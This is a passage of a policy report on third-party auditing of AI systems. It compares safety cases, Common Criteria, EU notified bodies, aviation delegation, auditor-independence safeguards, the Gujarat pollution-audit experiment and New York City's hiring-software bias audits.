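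In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. In an official review in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, had approved it without checking it properly. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

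An auditor of AI could guard against this by asking a second team to write the strongest argument that the system is unsafe. The auditor should also read the list of open hazards before the conclusion.

### The Common Criteria

A government that buys smart cards or network equipment usually cannot tell whether a product is secure. The Common Criteria, an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 15408, gives buyers a shared way to check. The manufacturer writes a "security target", which lists the product's security functions, the threats it should resist, and the conditions in which customers will use it. Buyers can also write a "protection profile", a set of requirements for one type of product. A licensed laboratory examines the product against the security target, and a national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate.

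The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels. At EAL1, the laboratory tests whether the security functions work. At EAL4, it also examines the design and source code, and at EAL7, the manufacturer must supply a mathematically verified design. A higher level means the laboratory had more evidence, not that the product resists more threats. A reader who sees only the level can therefore misunderstand it as easily as they could misunderstand an "AAL-1" label on an AI audit.

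Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002. The protection profile behind it assumed a well-managed group of non-hostile users, which is not a realistic assumption for computers on the internet. The following summer, the Blaster worm spread across computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was accurate, but customers would have had to read the assumptions to learn that it did not cover attacks by hostile users.

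Evaluations at the higher levels have missed serious flaws too. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues found that certified chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab reported a different flaw in Infineon's software, which had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations.

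If each of those 80 evaluations had even a 5% chance of finding the flaw, independent of the others, the chance that all would miss it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either the flaw was extremely hard to find or the laboratories shared a blind spot. AI specialists who all run the same tests might share one too.

Common Criteria evaluators grade an attack by awarding points for the time it took, the attackers' skill, the inside knowledge and equipment they needed, and how hard it was to get access. Under the general scoring table, an attack that takes one expert less than a week, using public information and ordinary tools, scores seven points and falls in the lowest category. An attack that takes several experts two months and needs sensitive design information scores 22, near the top.

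An AI red team could report its successes the same way, which would give the hospital far more information than a count of successful attacks. The scores would need frequent revision, however, because once somebody publishes the wording that defeats a model's safeguards, a novice can copy it in a minute. A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Brundage and colleagues note that in penetration testing, where hired experts attack a company's computer systems, a real state-backed attacker might succeed where a good simulation of one failed.

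The largest obstacle is speed. A Common Criteria evaluation can take many months, and the certificate applies only to the version the laboratory examined. The manufacturer can have the certificate extended to cover a minor change by documenting its effects, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Customers may therefore have to choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate. If an AI developer made 40 releases a year, its latest version would be uncertified for most of the year, so the laboratory would have to automate its tests and evaluate the process that produces the updates.

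### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

Before selling a breast implant in the EU, the manufacturer hires a notified body, a private organisation designated by a national authority, to assess it. No government agency approves the implant. For low-risk products, manufacturers can often declare conformity themselves, based on their own tests and documents. For high-risk products, according to Brundage and colleagues, a notified body must review the design, perform tests, and report on whether the manufacturer's declaration is correct.

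The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) got its implants approved with medical-grade silicone, then filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected an implant or the business records. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP's implants.

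An auditor with no expertise in silicone could have caught PIP's use of unapproved gel in breast implants by comparing the amount of approved gel it bought with the number of implants it made. For example, a factory that made 100,000 implants in a year, each containing 300 grams of gel, would have needed 30 tonnes of approved gel, and the supplier's invoices would have shown how much it bought. An auditor of an AI developer makes the same kind of comparison between the developer's release log and the versions that customers received.

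In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records. They had to act only when there was evidence that a device might not comply. Inspectors who see only what the manufacturer shows them are unlikely to find such evidence.

The EU's new medical-device regulation, which began to apply in 2021, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices. It also makes it harder to become a notified body. Only about 20 organisations had been designated under it when it took effect, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines for older devices to 2027 and 2028, partly because there were too few notified bodies. A government that suddenly required strict AI audits would probably face a similar shortage of auditors, and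 might then have to choose between delaying the requirement and accepting weak auditors.

A dishonest AI developer could deceive auditors as the breast implant maker PIP did, by showing them a careful model and selling customers a cheaper one. Auditors can send test prompts from ordinary customer accounts, which serves the same purpose as a surprise visit at much lower cost. They should also examine the developer's spending on computing, since a large unexplained bill may mean the developer left a model off its list.

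Medical device regulators also have a promising way to handle updates. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The agency approves the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. The hospital's vendor could, for example, get approval to retrain its model each month on the same types of record, as long as every new version passes the allergy test. Such a plan works for changes the vendor can foresee, so it would not cover an unexpected new ability.

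### Delegated certification in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to carry out checks on its behalf. These employees know the design well and have better access than any outsider, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can go wrong. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In March 2017 the FAA approved it by amending an existing certificate, a procedure in which reviewers concentrate on what has changed. One change was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a faulty reading could trigger it repeatedly.

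In October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. The following March an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after six minutes, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). MCAS had pushed the nose of both aircraft down.

The committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which reduced the FAA's scrutiny of it (Good Morning America). Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible never learned of the change. The company later acknowledged that it had assumed pilots would respond faster than they had in practice (AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). The design allowed pilots four seconds to react, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

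By this time Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. FAA managers also sometimes overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House report as quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote that report, but Boeing's own admission supports at least the finding about pilots.

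After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Even with this estimate, the agency had to decide how much risk to accept and for how long.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 limits how far the FAA can delegate the certification of safety-critical features, gives the agency a say in which company employees act on its behalf, and strengthens whistleblower protection. An expert panel required by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to interfere with these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff decisions. The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025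 it began sharing that job with Boeing in alternate weeks, which also lets it compare Boeing's work with its own.

Some delegation is probably unavoidable in AI, because a developer's engineers understand its models best and have the computers to test them. An auditor could let them run most of the tests, but should itself decide which changes are dangerous enough to need a full examination. Boeing avoided close scrutiny of its aircraft's most consequential feature largely by treating it as minor, and an AI developer could do the same by calling a new model an update.

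### Do these methods need a long record?

The main objection to borrowing from these fields is that their methods rest on experience that the AI field lacks. Engineers have observed valve failures for a century and know how valves fail. Aviation investigators have studied thousands of accidents, and banks can check a risk model against 250 trading days a year. An AI developer may replace its model after a few months, before anyone has learned how it fails.

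Defenders of borrowing these methods reply that process assurance and graded independence don't require such a record. An assessor can check whether engineers followed a strict development process without knowing how often the product will fail. A regulator can require a more independent assessor for a more dangerous system based only on the harm it could cause.

Practitioners in the older fields know less than the objection implies. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the sampling formula for controls, showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need more than 800 years. Nobody has tested aircraft software for that long, so regulators accept it mainly on evidence about its design and development. The Nimrod did have a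 30-year record, but that record made people less careful.

Graded independence works well because the IEC 61508 table requires more independence when a technology is new. But somebody still has to judge how dangerous the system is before choosing the grade, and the 737 MAX review got that judgment wrong. When nobody knows what a new AI model can do, the auditor should assume the higher grade until tests justify a lower one, though this would be expensive for developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

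The reply is weaker on process assurance. Engineers trust strict programming methods because they have decades of evidence that these methods prevent certain mistakes and can explain why. For example, a ban on hard-to-verify programming features helps reviewers find errors in ordinary code. No comparable set of methods exists for training a language model. An auditor could confirm that a developer cleaned its data, documented every training run and held all the required meetings, and still have little idea whether the model would deceive its users. Process assurance therefore also needs a record, but of which processes work rather than how often one product fails.

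Banking, safety engineering and product certification had already solved many of their technical problems, so the failures that remained were more often human ones. At JPMorgan somebody pressed the validators to hurry, PIP hid its gel, and Boeing misclassified MCAS. A lack of data does not seem to have caused any of these famous failures, and auditors of AI could look for the same problems today. But AI developers can also fail in technical ways that nobody yet knows how to test for.

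Auditors can adopt the rules on independence, surprise inspections, delegation and changes straight away. They can also apply the strict software methods to the conventional programs around a model, but they should not adopt the failure-rate targets. A developer that assigned its chatbot a safety integrity level would be claiming a failure rate that nobody has measured, on a scale designed for systems simple enough to verify.

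### The five methods compared

The comparison below groups safety cases with functional safety because engineers often use them for the same systems. "Access" means what the examiner can see, whether or not they look at it.

| Method | Stable criteria | Measurable failure rates | Access | Independence | Handling of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model validation | Broad principles; each bank sets its own limits | Often, by comparing forecasts with outcomes | Full for the bank's own models; partial for vendors' models | Usually the bank's own staff, separate from the developers | Validation of material changes and continuous monitoring; no fixed yearly review since 2026 |
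| IEC 61508 and safety cases | Detailed standard, though each safety case makes its own argument | Yes for hardware; mostly no for software | Design documents, staff and test records | Rises with the SIL, but may stay within one company | Review of each change, often with a return to an earlier design step |
| Common Criteria | Shared standard, but the manufacturer usually writes the security target | No; evaluators grade the effort an attack needs | Rises with the level, up to source code and formal proofs | Licensed laboratory under a national certification body | Certificate covers one version; major changes need a new evaluation |
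| EU notified bodies | Legal requirements and technical standards | Partly, from clinical data and reports of harm | Factory, design file and product samples; surprise visits since the reforms | Private body that the manufacturer hires and a national authority supervises | Approval of significant changes and yearly surveillance |
| Delegated aviation certification | Detailed regulations, with special conditions for new features | Yes for many parts; mostly no for software and pilots' reactions | Very deep, because the examiners work for the manufacturer | Weak for delegated staff; the FAA keeps more safety-critical decisions since 2020 | Amended certificate, with a review that concentrates on what changed |

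## Auditor independence, payment and oversight

An auditor who knows how to test a model may still not report the results. The breast implant maker PIP paid the inspectors who missed its use of industrial silicone gel, Boeing paid the employees who certified the 737 MAX, and AI developers usually pay their auditors. A hospital that relies on an audit it can't check needs some reason to believe that the auditor would have reported bad news.

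### Five threats to independence

Under IESBA's ethics code for accountants, auditors must be independent in mind and in appearance. An auditor who is friends with the developer's chief executive may not appear independent, even if the friendship doesn't affect the auditor's judgement, because a reasonable outsider would doubt that judgement. The code names five threats to independence, and an auditor who finds one must remove its cause, reduce it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work.

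Self-interest is the most familiar threat. If the developer provides 40% of an audit firm's income, a partner who gives it an adverse opinion may have to dismiss staff. For audits of listed companies' accounts, the code requires extra review when one client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running, and normally requires the firm to resign after five. Most AI audits fall outside that rule, and specialist firms would struggle to meet it. Even a firm that audited all six companies in the White House agreement and no one else, for equal fees, would get 16.7% of its income from each, which is over the limit.

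Self-review means judging one's own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them. If the firm wrote the rules for a filter and later found that it misses requests spread over several messages, reporting the flaw would mean admitting its own mistake. The firm might also fail to notice the flaw, because its auditors would probably think of the same attacks as the colleagues who wrote the rules.

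An advocacy threat arises when auditors promote a client's position. If the head of an audit firm tells a legislative committee that a client's AI models are too safe to need a new law, the firm's staff will find it awkward to report later that they are unsafe.

Familiarity comes from long or close relationships. The auditor may have shared an office with the developer's head of safety, or may hope to work for the developer next year. After six years of good reviews, the auditor may trust the safety team enough to stop reperforming its work.

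A client can intimidate an auditor by threatening to sue or replace it. An AI developer can also withhold early access to its next model, which would leave a specialist testing organisation with little to sell.

### Payment by the auditee

Auditors can be lenient even if a developer never asks for a false report, because they know the developer decides whether to hire them again. A firm with a reputation for raising few objections may also win more work.

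Shopping for an auditor can produce a lenient opinion even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the developer's safety reviews are inadequate, and any competent auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly finding them adequate. If the developer can sound out five auditors and hire the most sympathetic, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

if their mistakes are independent. The hospital sees only the report from the auditor who got the job.

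Fees for other services make the problem worse. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later banned auditors from selling many other services to the listed companies they audit. It also put a committee of independent directors in charge of choosing the auditor, though the company still pays for the audit.

Developers still pay their own auditors partly because they have the money, while their customers are scattered and each would rather another paid. Defenders of this arrangement also argue that auditors protect their reputations, since nobody will pay for an opinion that readers don't believe. This incentive works only if readers eventually learn which opinions were wrong. Investors usually find out when a company collapses, but a hospital may never trace a patient's allergic reaction to an AI summary that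 left out the allergy.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and described it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had been required to hire auditors, who visited in three seasons each year, measured the pollution and reported it to the regulator. The rules already included several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit team members needed technical degrees, and each team had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm had to leave a plant after three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

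Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a new system with four parts:

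- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks. Half of these took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

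Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors there had reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors had a habit of reporting figures just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean:

| Share of soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
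|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

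Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants strongly influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from plants far above them.

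Those plants had good reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten and reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. An honest audit of an AI developer would probably have less effect if nobody could act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had some effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise when it started. They also think the parts depend on each other. A well-paid auditor could still take money from the plant if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work without random assignment.

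They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, and some conclusions of AI audits are harder to check. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, and it could rerun the allergy test on the hospital's records. It can't so easily check an opinion that a model would not help make a weapon, because two skilled teams might honestly disagree.

There are also far fewer AI audits to check. An auditor who falsifies ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a back-check, has an 89% chance of facing at least one. An AI auditor who signs one false opinion a year would have only a 20% chance of being back-checked that year. But there are so few frontier developers that an overseer could repeat part of every audit.

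### Supply-chain auditors

Clothing and electronics brands use "social auditors" to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier, not the brand, paid for the audit, and when someone on the audit team had visited the supplier before.

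This was not an experiment, so other explanations are possible. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory has fixed them. But the result on payment is in the same direction as the one from Gujarat.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* found that less experienced and less trained supply-chain audit teams reported fewer violations. If AI audits grew faster than the supply of skilled auditors, the number of reported problems could fall even if the models were no safer.

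### Certificates without real testing

According to SEC OIG's *Data Center Company CEO to pay $1M in restitution to the SEC* (2026), a summary by the SEC's inspector general, the chief executive of a data-centre company invented a certifier to win a $10.7 million contract with the agency. The certifier claimed to inspect data centres, and he drafted letters in which it falsely gave his own the highest rating. Five years later he had an employee send the SEC an updated letter. Under an agreement filed in January 2026, prosecutors deferred the case in return for $1 million in restitution, a $500,000 penalty and 150 hours of community service. The company was AiNet, whose former chief executive paid $1.8 million to resolve a case of false claims, according to Hindustan Times' *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million to resolve case* (2026). A made-up certifier can deceive even the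 SEC, so a hospital should look up an AI auditor in an official register before reading its report.

Allegations against the startup Delve, which automates compliance work, are still in dispute. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company had produced fake evidence and written conclusions for auditors who approved them without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that if the certificates were flawed, the companies that relied on them might be liable. Delve denies faking anything. According to TechInformed, it told customers that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final opinions, and offered them free re-audits. The AICPA is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that it doesn't name.

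LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to more than 100 AI models, had reportedly used Delve for its earlier certification. After attackers published two malicious versions of its software in March, LiteLLM decided to get certified again through another vendor. It announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that an independent auditor had validated the new report. The attack does not show that the earlier reports were false, since companies with good controls also suffer attacks.

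The market for SOC 2 reports rewards speed, regardless of what happened at Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of vendors that sell evidence-collection tools, some promising results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors can't sign an opinion themselves, so some refer customers to accounting firms that can. An accounting firm that depends on these referrals has to please the vendor as well as the client. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which competes for the same work, complains of template reports that differ only in the client's logo.

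The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which accountants check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that the file from one engagement often does not reveal the problem. Where deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may now compare about five engagements led by different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work does not meet professional standards. An overseer of AI auditors could make the same comparison without knowing much about AI, because five companies with different products should not all need the same tests.

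### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. American law has a similar rule for financial audits, which bars a firm from auditing a listed company if, within the past year, one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit as an employee of that firm.

The objection is that the best people to test a frontier model have often just left a frontier developer. After two years away, they may know little about the current models. A narrower rule would bar them from auditing their former employer but let them audit its competitors. They might want a competitor to fail, though, so the overseer would have to watch for bias against the company being audited.

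Disclosure costs much less. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, and Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial ties. But readers may not know how much to discount an audit because of such ties. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not correct for it enough. A hospital told that the developer paid for an audit would face the same difficulty.

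Disclosure is more useful when it reveals a specific action. Listed American companies must announce when they replace their auditor and describe certain disagreements with the old one. An AI developer could be required to do the same, and to name every auditor it approached for the job. This would make it easier to see when a developer is shopping for a favorable auditor, especially alongside the standard contract terms that Brundage and colleagues propose.

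### Changing who pays and who chooses

Under pooled payment, developers would pay a levy into a fund, which would pay the auditors and have to set their fees. In Gujarat the researchers could calculate these from known laboratory charges, but nobody knows in advance how much testing a new model needs. If the fee is flat and too low, auditors will do less work, as they did under Gujarat's old system. The fund should therefore pay for computing separately and have someone repeat some of the tests.

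Insurers or customers could pay instead. As with AIUC, an insurer has reason to be strict only about the harms it covers. Large customers could share the cost of an audit, but they would probably want it to cover their own uses and not the developer's internal models. Government funding avoids both problems but depends on budgets and politics.

Random assignment stops the developer from choosing a lenient auditor. It worked in Gujarat, where there were dozens of audit firms, but there may be only three organisations able to test a model for a particular danger, and one of them may have helped build the model's safeguards. An overseer could exclude firms with conflicts of interest and choose randomly from the rest. If only one firm remains, appointing it for a single fixed term that the developer can't renew or cut short would at least remove the firm's incentive to please the developer.

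Politicians have been reluctant to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex securities, because the banks that issued them chose and paid the agencies. The final law called for a study first, and the SEC never introduced the system. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

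### Accreditation, liability and safe harbours

Accreditation bodies check whether an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial, for example against ISO/IEC 42006. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting frontier AI auditors in several tiers, with endorsements for specialties, so that a firm could qualify to audit security but not biological risks. Accreditation would keep out a certifier that exists only on paper. It is weaker against a skilled auditor with a reason to be lenient, as in Gujarat, where all the auditors were certified.

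Making auditors liable for careless work gives them a reason to resist pressure from the client, but it could also drive them out of the market. If a firm sees a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment, its expected loss is $1 million, more than the estimated cost of an AAL-1 engagement. A large accounting firm might accept that risk, but a small non-profit with excellent testers couldn't. Capping damages for honest negligence, but not for fraud, would keep much of the incentive. Auditors should not be liable just because a model they examined later caused harm.

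"Safe harbour" has two meanings in this debate. The first is protecting auditors and researchers from lawsuits or account bans when they test a model in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support this, provided that the auditor follows established practices and victims still have somebody to sue. The second is protecting a developer that has passed an audit. This gives developers a strong reason to volunteer for audits, but also to look for a lenient auditor, so it is sensible only if developers can't freely choose their auditors.

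### An audit regulator for AI

Before 2002, American accountants largely oversaw themselves. Firms reviewed each other, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects audit firms, and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms that audit listed companies at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a levy, and the SEC appoints its board.

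The record of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, is mixed. In 39% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2024, the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion, down from 46% the year before. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and more doubts about clients' survival, which suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter.

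In 2024 the SEC banned BF Borgers, a registered firm whose alleged misconduct inspections had failed to stop. The SEC accused it of ignoring audit standards in work behind more than 1,500 filings, and of copying old working papers and changing the dates. The PCAOB has also had independence problems. Current and former PCAOB staff who worked at KPMG or hoped to work there leaked lists of upcoming inspections to the firm, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

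The PCAOB's political position has also weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. The SEC forced out the PCAOB's chair that summer, then replaced most of its board and cut its 2026 budget by about 9%. The PCAOB's rulemaking agenda still includes auditor independence, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

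Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat parts of audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But it would compete with developers and auditors for a small number of specialists. The PCAOB's recent history also shows how much such a body depends on the government of the day. A levy fixed in law and long, staggered terms for board members would reduce that dependence, though a legislature can repeal both.

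*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that publishing more audit standards is harmful if the standards conflict, go out of date and have no one responsible for them. It proposes a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods as AI changes and would cover the whole development process. The argument for continual revision is strong for tests, which can become useless within months. The board would still need somebody to make auditors follow its standards, and developers could dominate it because they employ most of the experts.

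The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says it is too early to accredit AI assurance firms because technical standards are immature. It proposes starting with the people who do the work. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This is a reasonable way to build a profession, but a voluntary code does not address who pays the auditors.

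### State-licensed verifiers

Under another model, a state licenses private "independent verification organisations", and developers choose which one checks them. Hadfield and Clark set out the general idea earlier in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), where the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways to achieve them. Supporters expect these organisations to hire specialists and update their tests faster than a government agency could.

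California's SB 813 follows this approach. An early version would have given certified developers a legal defence against some injury claims.

Licensed verifiers that compete for developers' business are in much the same position as Gujarat's certified auditors. The state would have to check their results and withdraw licences from lenient verifiers. For medical summaries, it could do this by counting the allergies missed by the systems of each verifier's clients. But it couldn't judge verifiers of catastrophic risk by their results, because one that badly underestimates the risk of a once-in-20-years disaster would probably have a perfect record for years.

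### Strict rules and too few auditors

The British government's market research found 524 firms that supply AI assurance in the UK, 84 of them specialists. Most of the 524 probably couldn't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Suppose 100 people worldwide can lead such tests, but 50 of them have worked for a developer in the past two years, another 20 advise one and another 10 own shares in one. A rule that excludes all 80 would leave 20 people, or four teams of five. If the rule only bars people from auditing developers they have ties to, nearly all 100 could still audit at least one developer.

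A fee limit such as accountants' 15% rule would also favour large accounting firms over AI specialists, because the large firms have thousands of other clients. Desai adds that expensive audits could shut out small developers. An overseer could first apply the strictest rules to the most dangerous models and give specialist firms a few years to find more clients.

The Gujarat results suggest that this conflict between independence and supply is smaller than it looks. The same audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them properly and checked their work, and in both years more auditors wanted to join than the researchers could use. It therefore seems better to start by changing how auditors are paid and checked than by banning people based on their careers. The partner who signs the opinion should have no ties to the developer. A specialist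 with a disclosed past tie can contribute as an outside expert, as long as someone without such a tie repeats the most important tests.

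## What audits of deployed algorithms have found

Since July 2023, New York City employers that use certain kinds of hiring software have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. That autumn, Wright and colleagues looked for the audit reports of 391 employers and found 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Job seekers at the other 373 couldn't tell whether the employer used such software or, if it did, whether an auditor had examined it, so rules on auditor independence did little for them.

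### The New York bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens applicants for jobs or promotions. Employers may use such software only if an auditor has checked it for bias and they give the required notices, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The department enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

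The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. The software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But a single ratio can mislead, because with groups this small, software that treated men and women alike would still produce a gap of ten or more people about 18% of the time.

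Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose software advances women at a third of the men's rate can comply by publishing that figure and notifying applicants, although other discrimination laws still apply. Because the auditor calculates the ratio without testing it against a threshold, a bias audit is closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement than to an assurance engagement.

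For software that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, women are selected at a quarter of the men's rate. The auditor would miss this even after applying the formula correctly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process.

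### Why so few audits are public

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about the software. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

This doesn't show that the rest broke the law. Software is covered only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning an outsider who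 finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

Employers with bad results also have a reason to keep them private. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken its report down before the search began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

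The auditors in those interviews mostly thought the law well meant but badly flawed. They disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some only calculated the ratios, while others also advised clients on reducing bias or prepared their data for the audit, which raises a self-review threat. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and called it independent. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data.

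### What the published audits contain

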